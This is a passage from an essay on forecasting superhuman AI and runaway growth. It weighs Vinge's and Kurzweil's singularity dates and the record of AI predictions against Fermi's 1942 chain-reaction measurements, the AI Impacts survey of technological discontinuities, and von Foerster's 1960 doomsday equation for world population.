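The second step is convincing about the content of discoveries but less so about their pace. Chip engineers in 1975 could not have described the manufacturing methods of 2005, yet Moore's law predicted well how many transistors those methods would fit on a chip. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish progress by "grind", where the work of many engineers averages out to a fairly steady trend, from progress by insight. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, depends on insight. Mathematicians have known exactly what they want to prove since 1859, but they seldom try to predict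 when it will be proved. If AI requires insights, its timing is even harder to predict, because forecasters don't know what the missing ideas are.

Popper's argument gives Vinge's claim only limited support, because it applies to any period in which knowledge grows, 1893 as much as 1993, and so doesn't single out superhuman intelligence as the point where prediction fails. Faster discovery would gradually shorten the range of useful forecasts, but never reduce it to zero. Suppose forecasts of daily life stay useful for twenty years at the present rate of discovery. If discovery sped up tenfold, they would stay useful for two years, and if it sped up a hundredfold, for about ten weeks.

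### The black hole comparison

Popular accounts often explain Vinge's wall by comparing it to a black hole, and many of them confuse two of its parts. According to general relativity, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, where density becomes infinite and the theory stops working. Around the centre is the event horizon, a boundary from inside which nothing can escape, not even light. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* contains a passage saying that Vinge compared the event to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", but the horizon is at the edge. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, also confuses the two on his site The Technium, where he describes an object passing the point of no return and calls that a singularity.

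The confusion matters because theory fails at a singularity, whereas a horizon only prevents observation. Soft Machines' blog post *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* calls the centre of a black hole a double mystery, since physicists lack the theory that would apply there and the horizon hides it from view. General relativity still works just inside the horizon of a large black hole, so physicists can calculate what an astronaut would meet there, although no signal can come back to confirm the answer.

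Vinge's claim that our models must be discarded is about whether our theories still apply, and the comparison to an event horizon doesn't support it. If the comparison means only that no information reaches us from the other side, the same is true of the whole future, and we can still make forecasts about next week.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the singularity after Vinge, explicitly treated it as a horizon. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He thought the transformation would be so profound that seeing past it would be difficult. But he also thought people could still use their intelligence to infer something about life beyond it, which gives up the claim that nothing can be known.

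### Dating an event that nobody can see past

Vinge extended a curve to date the Singularity, then claimed that such extrapolation breaks down there. These claims are compatible, because predicting when the Singularity will happen is different from predicting what follows it. The black hole comparison illustrates this, since astronomers can calculate the position of a horizon from outside. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon is about three kilometres from the centre, whatever is inside.

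The reply makes Vinge's position consistent, but his date still needs evidence. Popper's argument counts against the date if superhuman intelligence depends on discoveries that nobody has made. Vinge partly conceded this, since he expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation" and therefore to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

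Even the hardware part was uncertain. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power and another minority thought the gap might be as much as ten billionfold. Most participants expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings and a ten-billionfold gain takes 33. At two years per doubling, computers would have matched the brain by about 2012 on the smaller estimate of the gap and about 2058 on the larger one.

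Kurzweil has been more definite. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has often named 2029 as the year by which an AI will match people in every ability. He says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, and he calls this second event the Singularity.

He thinks he can date these events because the growth of computing is smooth. Exponential growth does help forecasters, because large errors in the target cause only modest errors in the date. Kurzweil's estimates of the computing needed to reproduce the brain's functions range from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. If computing power doubled every year, this hundredfold uncertainty would move the date by less than seven years.

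But Kurzweil points out that an exponential curve looks the same at every point. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes and then to 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the growth from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million had the same shape on a chart and changed the world. We can therefore use the curve to predict when computing will reach a certain level, but not whether that level will transform society. For that, Kurzweil needs a separate argument about what the computers will be able to do.

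Kurzweil has kept his 2045 date even though his figure for the size of the change has varied. His earlier figure was a billion. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes him as expecting minds to expand "many millions-fold" by 2045.

### Which curve, and which meaning of the word

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, objects that Kurzweil and others have chosen the wrong curve. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which accelerates and then levels off at a ceiling, as a population does when food runs short. The usual formula for an S-curve, the logistic, begins almost exactly like an exponential. At 1% of its ceiling, a quantity is only 1% below the exponential that matched it at the start. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is 10%, and at half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high. Forecasters therefore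 can't tell the two curves apart from early data. Both fit the milestones that Modis collected from the history of the universe. If the intervals between later milestones stopped shrinking, that would be evidence for the S-curve.

This is a good reason to distrust a long extrapolation. Modis also regards S-shaped growth as a natural law that covers technology, which is harder to defend. Even if growth must eventually level off, a forecaster needs to know the height of the ceiling, and Modis has acknowledged weaknesses in fitted S-curves, such as the tendency of fitting programs to place the ceiling too low. Computing has also moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors, and each new technology continued the overall trend after the previous one leveled off. Kurzweil accepts that an extrapolation is valid only if some technology is available to continue the trend.

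Other critics argue that the word "singularity" fails whether it is taken literally or as a metaphor. Literally, it means a point where an equation gives an infinite value. For example, a simple formula for water going down a drain makes its speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so the speed at the centre is infinite. This shows only that the formula has left something out. As a metaphor for very rapid change, the word depends on trend curves, and an S-curve fits the same data. The critics conclude that the word is meaningless and that we should stop using it.

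The objection to the literal reading applies to few of its targets, since Kurzweil disowns infinity and Vinge's argument never needed it. The objection to the metaphorical reading works better against Kurzweil than against Vinge. Vinge used a trend to set his date, but he expected a break because he thought more intelligent minds would drive progress faster. The strength of that claim doesn't depend on the word "singularity", and the critics accept that superhuman machines may arrive.

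Another objection is that these writers are historicists, meaning that they treat the course of history as fixed. Popper distinguished laws, which hold without exception, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. Kurzweil's dates extend a trend, so they are open to this objection. Defenders of Marx, Popper's main target, reply that he described tendencies rather than inevitable outcomes, as an article in Mises Wire notes. Vinge could make a similar reply, because he said only that the Singularity will happen if it can, and he described what the world would look like if it didn't. But he also thought that economic and military competition would keep progress going even if every government feared the result. This is a claim about the direction of history, and governments might prove it wrong.

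### The record of dated predictions

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 published AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. This rule reduces Vinge's window to 2017, 24 years after he wrote.

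Forecasts often differed by fifty years, even among people the paper classed as experts. About a third of the expert forecasts (21 of 62) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that expert forecasts resembled those that had already failed.

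The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala's paper appeared to have used a column recording whether the forecast relied on expert authority, rather than on a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and three others were on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error, and Armstrong regrouped the forecasts by the forecaster's field. The "AGI researchers" here are those working specifically on general, human-level AI.

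| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they no longer look alike. The collection as a whole still shows a preference for dates about two decades away, and that preference is strongest among the people trying to build such systems.

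Public predictions are also a biased sample. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from the collection and kept 65 predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. These predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. The group had expected this because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. Apart from six very early forecasts that were unusually optimistic, forecasts from before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future.

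One popular explanation for the dates is that forecasters hope to be rescued from death. In 1993, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about colleagues who expected to upload their minds into computers. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that each of them had predicted the technology would arrive around his seventieth birthday. Maes kept no data. Kelly combined her observation with a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau. His *The Maes-Garreau Point* proposed the Maes–Garreau law, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly's own collection of predictions gave the law weak support, since only half of the forecasters expected the Singularity before they died, even assuming they would live to 100.

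Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, that people predict AI will arrive at the very end of their lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Kelly's looser law could still hold, but it is easy to satisfy, since anyone under fifty who says "twenty years" will probably satisfy it. If hope of rescue were driving these predictions, older forecasters should have predicted shorter waits, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, effectively zero.

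Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates have not yet been proved wrong. In October 2026 Vinge's window had a little over four years left. He was right that the Singularity would not happen before 2005, though the "thirty years" in his abstract ran out in 2023. He also said that if the Singularity were not coming, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of more complex chips, but transistor counts kept rising well after that.

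Kurzweil's 2029 forecast had about three years left and his 2045 forecast about nineteen. AI systems were improving quickly, but people still disagreed about whether any of them matched humans in every area. Whether the 2029 forecast is judged correct may depend on its wording. Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by that year, meaning that it could pass for a person in conversation. A machine could do that long before it could do everything a person can. In 2010 he scored his own past forecasts as 86% accurate, but some independent assessors have scored them much lower.

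One of Kurzweil's intermediate forecasts, made in 2006, was that researchers would work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years and then apply them to computers. That time has passed, and neuroscientists have not worked out those principles. AI has advanced mainly by training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, so if a machine does meet the 2029 date, it will probably not be by the route Kurzweil used to justify that date.

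## The first nuclear reactor, 1942

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor had measurements of its feedback loop, whereas I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil had none of the loops they wrote about. In October and November 1942, Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago built the reactor, Chicago Pile-1, by stacking graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in a squash court. The group calculated where the reactor's threshold lay before reaching it, and crossed it on 2 December.

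### The reproduction factor

A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In his declassified report on the pile, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), Fermi assumed an average of 2.2 new neutrons per fission. Many of these neutrons don't cause another fission, because uranium absorbs them without splitting, graphite or impurities absorb them, or they escape through the surface of the pile.

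The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation, after all these losses. It is a loop gain, with each generation being one trip round the loop. If k is 0.9, a burst of a thousand neutrons dies out within about 70 generations. If k is exactly 1, the reaction stays at a steady level, and physicists call the pile critical. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something lowers k.

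A bigger pile has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes and k is higher. Before construction, the group built smaller test piles to measure k for a pile of infinite size, the highest value it could reach. They put neutron sources near the bottom and recorded how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. The results were about 1.07 with uranium metal, and 1.04 or 1.03 with uranium oxide, depending on the graphite. All three were above 1, so the group knew before building the real pile that there was a threshold, and that a large enough pile of any of these materials would become critical.

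### Finding the critical layer

Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, so even a pile below the threshold contains some. If S spontaneous neutrons appear in each generation, and each neutron produces an average of k in the next, the total settles at S/(1 − k), by the same sum as for any other feedback loop. The total rises steeply as k approaches 1, which makes it hard to extrapolate, but its inverse, (1 − k)/S, falls towards zero. An experimenter can plot the inverse against the size of the pile and extend the line to zero to find the critical size.

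Every night Fermi's group left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and every morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi then divided R², the square of the pile's effective radius, by A, the foil's activity. He included R² because the activity at the centre would rise with the square of the radius even if k for an infinite pile were exactly 1. In that case R²/A would stay constant. In the real pile it fell steadily:

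| Layers built | Foil activity, A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Critical layer, from a straight line through this row and the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi drew a curve through his twelve measurements and found that it reached zero at about layer 56. The group built 57 layers. With all the neutron absorbers removed, k was about 1.0006.

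The straight-line estimates in the last column start too low because the curve flattens towards the end. These errors were on the safe side, since a builder who trusted the early estimates would have become careful too soon. The estimates improved as the pile grew. Near the threshold, the amplification in any loop is hardest to predict, but the threshold is easier to locate because little of the curve is left to extrapolate.

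The forecast made before construction was less accurate. According to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The designers had deliberately allowed a wide margin. Fermi also concluded that the test piles had given a value of k that was 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That error is under half a percent, but the critical size depends on how far k for an infinite pile exceeds 1, and the excess was only about 0.05. By Fermi's figures, the test results imply a critical radius of about 367 centimetres for the materials as the group laid them, compared with an actual radius of about 355.

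The experimenters also chose when to cross the threshold. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, held k well below 1 until someone pulled them out. Fermi was so confident of the result that he stopped for lunch first, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. Norman Hilberry, who stood by with an axe to cut the rope of an emergency control rod, later recalled that he "felt silly as hell". "We all knew the scientific work would be all right", he said in an account published by Argonne National Laboratory. The Army was confident enough to acquire land in Tennessee and commit millions of dollars before the test, according to a history from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency.

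### Why the growth was slow

With the cadmium out, the intensity of the reaction doubled about every minute. The group let it rise to half a watt, and then an automatic safety device pulled in the control rods. Ten days later they ran the pile at 200 watts and went no higher, because of the radiation outside the building.

The reaction would have grown much faster if every neutron had appeared at the moment of fission. Most do, and physicists call these prompt neutrons. Fewer than 1% are delayed neutrons, which fragments of the split nucleus release seconds later. In a graphite pile, a generation of prompt neutrons lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 generations, so a reaction with only prompt neutrons would have doubled about once a second.

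Delayed neutrons, which make up about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission, slowed the growth of the reaction. Without them, k in Chicago Pile-1 would have been about 0.994. The prompt neutrons alone could not sustain the reaction, so each increase had to wait for the delayed neutrons. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a declassified report on a later experiment, gives this as the reason the early reactors were easy to control.

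The pile therefore had another threshold, at a k of about 1.0065, above which the prompt neutrons alone can sustain growth. At k = 1.01, the reaction would double in about a fifth of a second. So two piles past k = 1 can differ by less than 1% in k, yet operators would have minutes to react to one and no time to react to the other.

The group knew about the delay more than six months before the pile ran. The Smyth Report quotes an experiment on delayed neutrons that three physicists had written up by May 1942. The pile was simple to operate. Fermi wrote that an operator could hold it at a constant level by occasionally moving a strip a centimetre or two, mostly to allow for changes in air pressure.

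### Castle Bravo

Twelve years later, American weapons designers badly underestimated a nuclear explosion. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They had forecast a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but the bomb yielded 15. The explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers, and its effects reached ships outside the calculated danger zone.

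The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The lithium in the bomb's fuel was 40% lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fast neutrons can also make tritium from lithium-7, and the designers supposedly ignored this reaction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle collider in court, cites Bravo as an example of incomplete modelling for this reason.

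Bates and Chadwick (2024), two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory behind the original forecast, reject that explanation in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that the designers treated lithium-7 crudely. The laboratory's estimate of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when they simulated the bomb with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at the rival Livermore laboratory got similar results with different programs. Their article gives no figures for the simulations, so outsiders can't check them. Still, agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than a story that insiders and popular historians had repeated for decades. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations had some other fault, perhaps in how they represented materials at extreme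 pressures, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood.

Castle Koon, another test in the same series, is a clearer case of a forecast that left out an effect. Its designers expected about one megaton and got 0.11. Later analysis showed that neutrons from the bomb's first stage had heated the second stage too early. The designers knew the laws of fission and fusion, but their forecast was nine times too high because they had not allowed for this one effect.

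Nobody had doubted that these bombs would explode, and the designers chose the dates. They got the size of the explosions wrong because it depends on everything that feeds or stops the reaction before the bomb blows itself apart. Fermi's group could add a layer, measure, and stop, but a bomb goes through the whole process in one step, so its designers discover an omission only after it explodes.

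### The chain reaction as an analogy

Leading physicists had dismissed atomic power a decade before the pile. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, called it "moonshine". Nobody had discovered fission yet, so there was no known loop whose gain he could estimate. His mistake shows that an expert's denial is weak evidence when the mechanism is still undiscovered, which fits Popper's point about future knowledge. But it does not support predicting a runaway without measuring the loop, because many things that experts dismissed have never happened.

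Yudkowsky has used the pile as a model of self-improving AI, with k as the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. A machine with k just below 1 and another with k just above 1 might look almost identical from outside, but only the second would keep improving.

This explains well how a small change can matter, but nobody has measured k for intelligence as Fermi measured it for neutrons. The neutrons in the pile were much alike, so he could count them, and a ratio that held for one generation also held for the next. Improvements to an AI system differ in size, so a researcher would have to choose a unit of improvement before measuring k, and then keep measuring because k might change with every round.

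The pile's k did not depend on how many neutrons it contained, so its growth was only exponential, whereas the feedback loop Good described may get stronger with each round. The chain reaction shows that a feedback system can have a sharp threshold, but it is not evidence for faster-than-exponential growth.

People who cite the atomic bomb as an example of sudden change are usually thinking of Hiroshima, but they disagree about how much of that suddenness came from the physics. *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that it is a mistake to credit the chain reaction alone, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the technical progress. A commenter replied that this kind of analysis relies on measures and time periods chosen to make a real break look gradual. Both can be right, because the production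 effort took years and the public learned of it only when the first bomb fell.

### How common are large jumps?

The bomb was a jump in explosive power. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, said that an amount of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up just over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. She noted that some observers expect a similar leap in AI, partly because developers can use a new algorithm without building a factory.

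To find out how unusual such leaps are, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change and looked for historical data. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of progress, at the previous rate, that arrived ahead of time. For example, if a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The project recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

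*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 38 trends. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and 12 of the trends (32%) contained at least one. Besides nuclear weapons, the ten include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear discontinuities.

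Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. AI Impacts (2015), the project's main page, adds that they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. An invention can therefore be a huge jump on one measure and perhaps no jump on another. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had no discontinuity of more than ten years.

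The 32% is a poor base rate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They describe their figures as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had undergone a big discontinuity, then assumed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 8%. His selection is fairer, but he based his judgements mostly on encyclopedia entries, and the one third is a guess.

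One commenter on Sempere's post objected that a development may look smooth on a graph drawn years later because a few specialists were watching the numbers rise, while everyone else experienced it as a shock. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. This is a fair objection to using the survey to predict how well society would cope with a change, but not to using it to predict the change itself. For example, rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and any rocket with enough range to cross the Atlantic had to travel far faster than a plane. Grace thinks that someone watching both trends could have forecast the jump from planes to missiles.

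A discontinuity may also mark the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking.

The choice of curve also matters. The project normally assumed that past progress was linear or exponential, which put the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had been following a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. By many measures, no one built a bigger ship for another forty years.

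## The population doomsday equation, 1960

World population, like warship size, has a history that fits a hyperbola. In November 1960 the journal *Science* published an article that fitted one to about two thousand years of data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to the United Nations estimate that *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) compares with the formula.

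The lead author, Heinz von Foerster, was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a prominent figure in cybernetics. He wrote the article with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They supplied a mechanism, a formula, a margin of error and a date, so anyone could check their work against new population figures, as people did for the next 66 years.

### From cooperation to a date

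Biologists usually write the growth of a population as dN/dt = a·N, where N is the number of individuals and a is births minus deaths per individual per year. In a confined space, a tends to fall as N rises, because the animals compete for food and room. If this decline is linear, the population follows an S-curve and levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle.

The American biologist Raymond Pearl had applied the S-curve to human population growth. Time's *Flattened Population* reported his forecast when the world had about 2.1 billion people. He expected the population to level off at 2.6 billion about 160 years later, but it reached 3 billion in 1960.

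Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, thought the S-curve failed for people because people can communicate. Flies can only compete, but people can form coalitions, and a closely linked population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play that game better, with more minds to invent medicines and grow food. The authors therefore let a rise with N:

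a = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. Putting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the growth law dx/dt = c·x^p with an exponent above 1, so it blows up at a finite date. The quantity N^(−1/k) falls by a₀/k every year and reaches zero at a date the authors called t₀, or "doomsday". If τ is the number of years left until then, N^(−1/k) equals (a₀/k)·τ, and therefore

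N = K/τ^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k

The growth rate, a, works out as k/τ.

To find the constants, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/τ^0.99

with t₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% on average (the root mean square).

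The paper introduced the growth rate a as only a "weak function" of the population N, but its fit to the data made the dependence strong. With k at 0.99, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, so the population doubles each time half the time left before doomsday passes. In 1960, with 67 years left, the formula gave a growth rate of 1.5% a year and a doubling by about 1994. The next doubling would take 17 years and the one after that about eight.

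The fit gives a date of 2026.87, which could be any day from 12 to 16 November because it is rounded to two decimals, and the margin of error is eleven years wide. The fit therefore cannot single out Friday the 13th. Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) claims that the date was von Foerster's birthday and that no complex model produced it, but the year did come from the fit. The birthday and the superstition about Friday the 13th probably explain why the 1960 paper named an exact day.

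They also ran the formula backwards. It gave about 200,000 people a million years ago and a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. They admitted that the theory did not hold that far back.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960, according to the paper, the forecast needed an extrapolation of only 4% beyond the last observation. That figure is correct for calendar time, but the extrapolation in population runs from under 3 billion to infinity, which takes infinitely many doublings.

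### The letters

The article reached Time, The New York Times and the comic strip *Pogo*. Specialists were more critical. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) opened a correspondence that filled eleven pages of *Science* that March, including the original authors' reply. The demographer Ansley Coale joined a second round in June. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes critics who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd".

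The replies defended the mathematics in a deadpan tone. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a historian's account based on von Foerster's private papers, establishes that von Foerster wrote them alone, although they carried all three names. He had trained as a magician in Austria and did not like to reveal a trick. *Science* once sent him a letter it planned to print. He submitted a withering rebuttal, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his answer in a hurry.

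In April 1962 the three authors published another piece, on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts" in population studies. Demographers use "projection" for a conditional statement about what will happen if present rates continue, and "forecast" for a claim about what will probably happen. By that standard the 1960 article was a projection, since its subtitle said that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", although its main title, "Doomsday" followed by a date, omitted the condition.

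Physicists were more receptive. Keay, who taught physics at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, described the theory favourably in a newspaper in 1961 and credited its success to a factor that earlier studies had missed. In *Binary Population Growth Processes*, Fowler (1983) still defended a version in which the yearly increase depends on the square of the population. The much later *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the 1960 result "a striking discovery" and takes it as a sign that simple laws can describe social evolution.

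### Ahead of schedule

The formula did well at first. *Papers on World Population*, Stuart Umpleby's chronology of the debate, lists two later checks in *Science*. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target. The formula gave about 3.6 billion for that year, but the world's population had already passed 4 billion. In 1987 Umpleby reported that population was "still ahead of schedule". It had reached 5 billion, compared with the formula's 4.7 billion.

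Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) repeats MacEachern's judgement that the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts during the 1970s and 1980s. World population fell below the formula's predictions in about 1993. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000 and about 27 billion for 2020.

The table compares the formula with the years in which world population reached successive billions, as listed by Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), and with the UN figure for 2026. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the previous row.

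| Year | World population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth rate | Formula's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 2 | 1.9 | – | – |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 2011 | 7 | 11.6 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 205 | 1.1% | 21% |

The last two columns show that the growth rate was falling between 1974 and 1987, while the formula required it to rise. The population stayed above the curve only because it had built up a lead earlier. Judged by the total alone, doomsday was ahead of schedule in 1987, but the growth rate showed that the acceleration, which was the whole basis for the date, had stopped.

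If we put the actual population into the formula and solve for doomsday, the date keeps moving later. The 1974 population gives 2020, the 1987 population gives 2024, the 2011 population gives 2037, and today's gives about 2048.

In a 1990 article, Umpleby described the dispute as a scientific revolution in demography, in which natural scientists had seen an instability that demographers assumed did not exist. Three years later, world population fell below the level the equation predicted.

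### Why the good years proved so little

If population had grown at a constant 1.48% a year from 1960, the formula's own rate for that year, it would have stayed within 7% of the doomsday curve until about 1982. The population estimates used in the paper had a typical error of 7%. For more than twenty years, exponential growth, which has no doomsday date, would therefore have matched the formula about as well as the historical data did.

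Even the formula's forecast for 2000 was not especially alarming. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the growth rate of the 1950s, if it continued, would produce 7.41 billion people by that year. The doomsday equation gives half a billion fewer. The formula's successes up to 1987 are evidence that population kept growing at roughly 2% a year, which many other curves also implied. The demographers who did worse seem to have expected the slowdown too early, while von Foerster's curve left it out.

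The margin of 5.5 years is misleading for a similar reason. It measures how far the date might move if population follows a hyperbola and only the constants are uncertain, so it leaves out the possibility that growth will change form. Even if growth stays hyperbolic, the date is less certain than the margin suggests. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, lets readers adjust the constants and reports that a doomsday near 2100, with k at 1.17, also fits reasonably well. That fit is judged by eye on a chart that includes later data, so it is looser than the 1960 fit. Still, the two curves look similar on the chart, even though they end more than seventy years apart.

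### What broke the loop

The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and by 1960 it was already possible to see that it could not keep rising for long. The 1960 paper stated that holding the population steady would mean cutting the birth rate to about half, so births must have been running at about twice the rate of deaths. If doctors had then abolished death and the birth rate had stayed the same, the growth rate would have doubled and then risen no further. In the formula, the growth rate doubles by 1993 and keeps rising.

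After that, only more births per person could keep the population on the curve. By late 2025, the formula requires one birth a year for every man, woman and child, even if nobody dies. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) mentions critics who complained that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. The required birth rate is enough to show they were right, without any assumption about food or space.

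The demographer Dean Spears, in a Popular Science interview quoted by Último Segundo, says the model was wrong about the cause of the boom. Growth accelerated mainly because fewer people, especially children, died. The paper's mechanism could account for this, since cooperation produced the medicine and food that reduced deaths. But a death rate can fall only so far, so a feedback loop that works by lowering it must weaken as the rate gets low.

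This explains why growth had to stop accelerating, but not why it then slowed, which happened because births fell as well. In the usual sequence, which demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, birth rates follow some decades later, and population surges in between. Pielke attributes the smaller families to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. Others emphasise contraception, or argue that parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family they want. If that last explanation is right, the improved survival that drove the boom also helped to end it after a delay, a feedback loop that the 1960 equation does not include.

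Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, who says that von Foerster got the picture right "just as that picture ceased to be right". The population growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, and Cohen adds that nobody knew it then.

Some people did identify the right mechanism. Pearl expected his curve to flatten partly because of contraception and later marriage, although his ceiling was far too low. In the early 1970s the science editor John Maddox argued in *The Numbers Game* that there were already signs that "natural social" forces would check the fastest-growing populations within a few decades. Neither man could have inferred this by fitting a curve to past totals, because the 24 estimates covered a period before any such slowdown in world population.

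### Did the forecast defeat itself?

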